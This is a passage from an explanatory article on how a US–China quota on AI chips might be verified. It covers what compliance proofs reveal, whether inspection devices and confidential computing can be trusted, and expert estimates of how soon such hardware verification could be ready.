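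Even perfect proofs would not hide everything. If the quota forced a state to scrap chips, its rival would know that the state had been above the quota and was probably close to it afterwards. A state that bargained hard for a quota of 50 would also signal that it expected to need about that much. Proving compliance with a quota hides a state's total well only when that total is far below the quota.

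That might be China's position if its quota allowed for growth. It is less clear how much Beijing would gain from keeping the secret, because it already publishes a national computing total. A ceiling would help China mainly if that figure is inflated, because Beijing could then comply without admitting the exaggeration. The United States would gain little either way, since outsiders can already estimate most of its stock.

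### Who would build and trust the equipment

An inspected state may suspect that the maker of any inspection device has hidden something in it. In the INF inspections, the Soviets complained even about slightly oversized images from the American scanner. A faulty or rigged device in a data center could leak far more.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about separate devices than about new features inside AI chips. The devices could take as little as several months to design and install. They do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could make them together in older factories and test them. New features inside chips would take several years to spread and might need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

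Some AI chips already have confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner while approved code runs. Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's version of this feature, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing is secure against every state. Baker and colleagues say that chips without good security might need replacing, which would probably be harder for China because it cannot freely buy Nvidia's newest chips.

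The inspected state could dismantle some of its rival's devices before using the others. If ten of 100 devices contained a hidden transmitter, opening 20 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the engineers recognize the flaw. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Their design therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Proofs also avoid the need for a trusted processor, but they take so much computation that they are limited to small calculations.

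In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues considered none of the technical methods ready for use against a capable state, but found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported a wider range of opinion on developing hardware that could verify agreements between states, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

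The 2026 prototypes suggest that the parts can work, but do not yet show that they can withstand a government trying to defeat them. They also focus more on what chips are doing than on how many there are. A quota agreed in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on inspectors counting chips. The inspectors would not need to examine the models, but they would learn roughly how many chips each side had.
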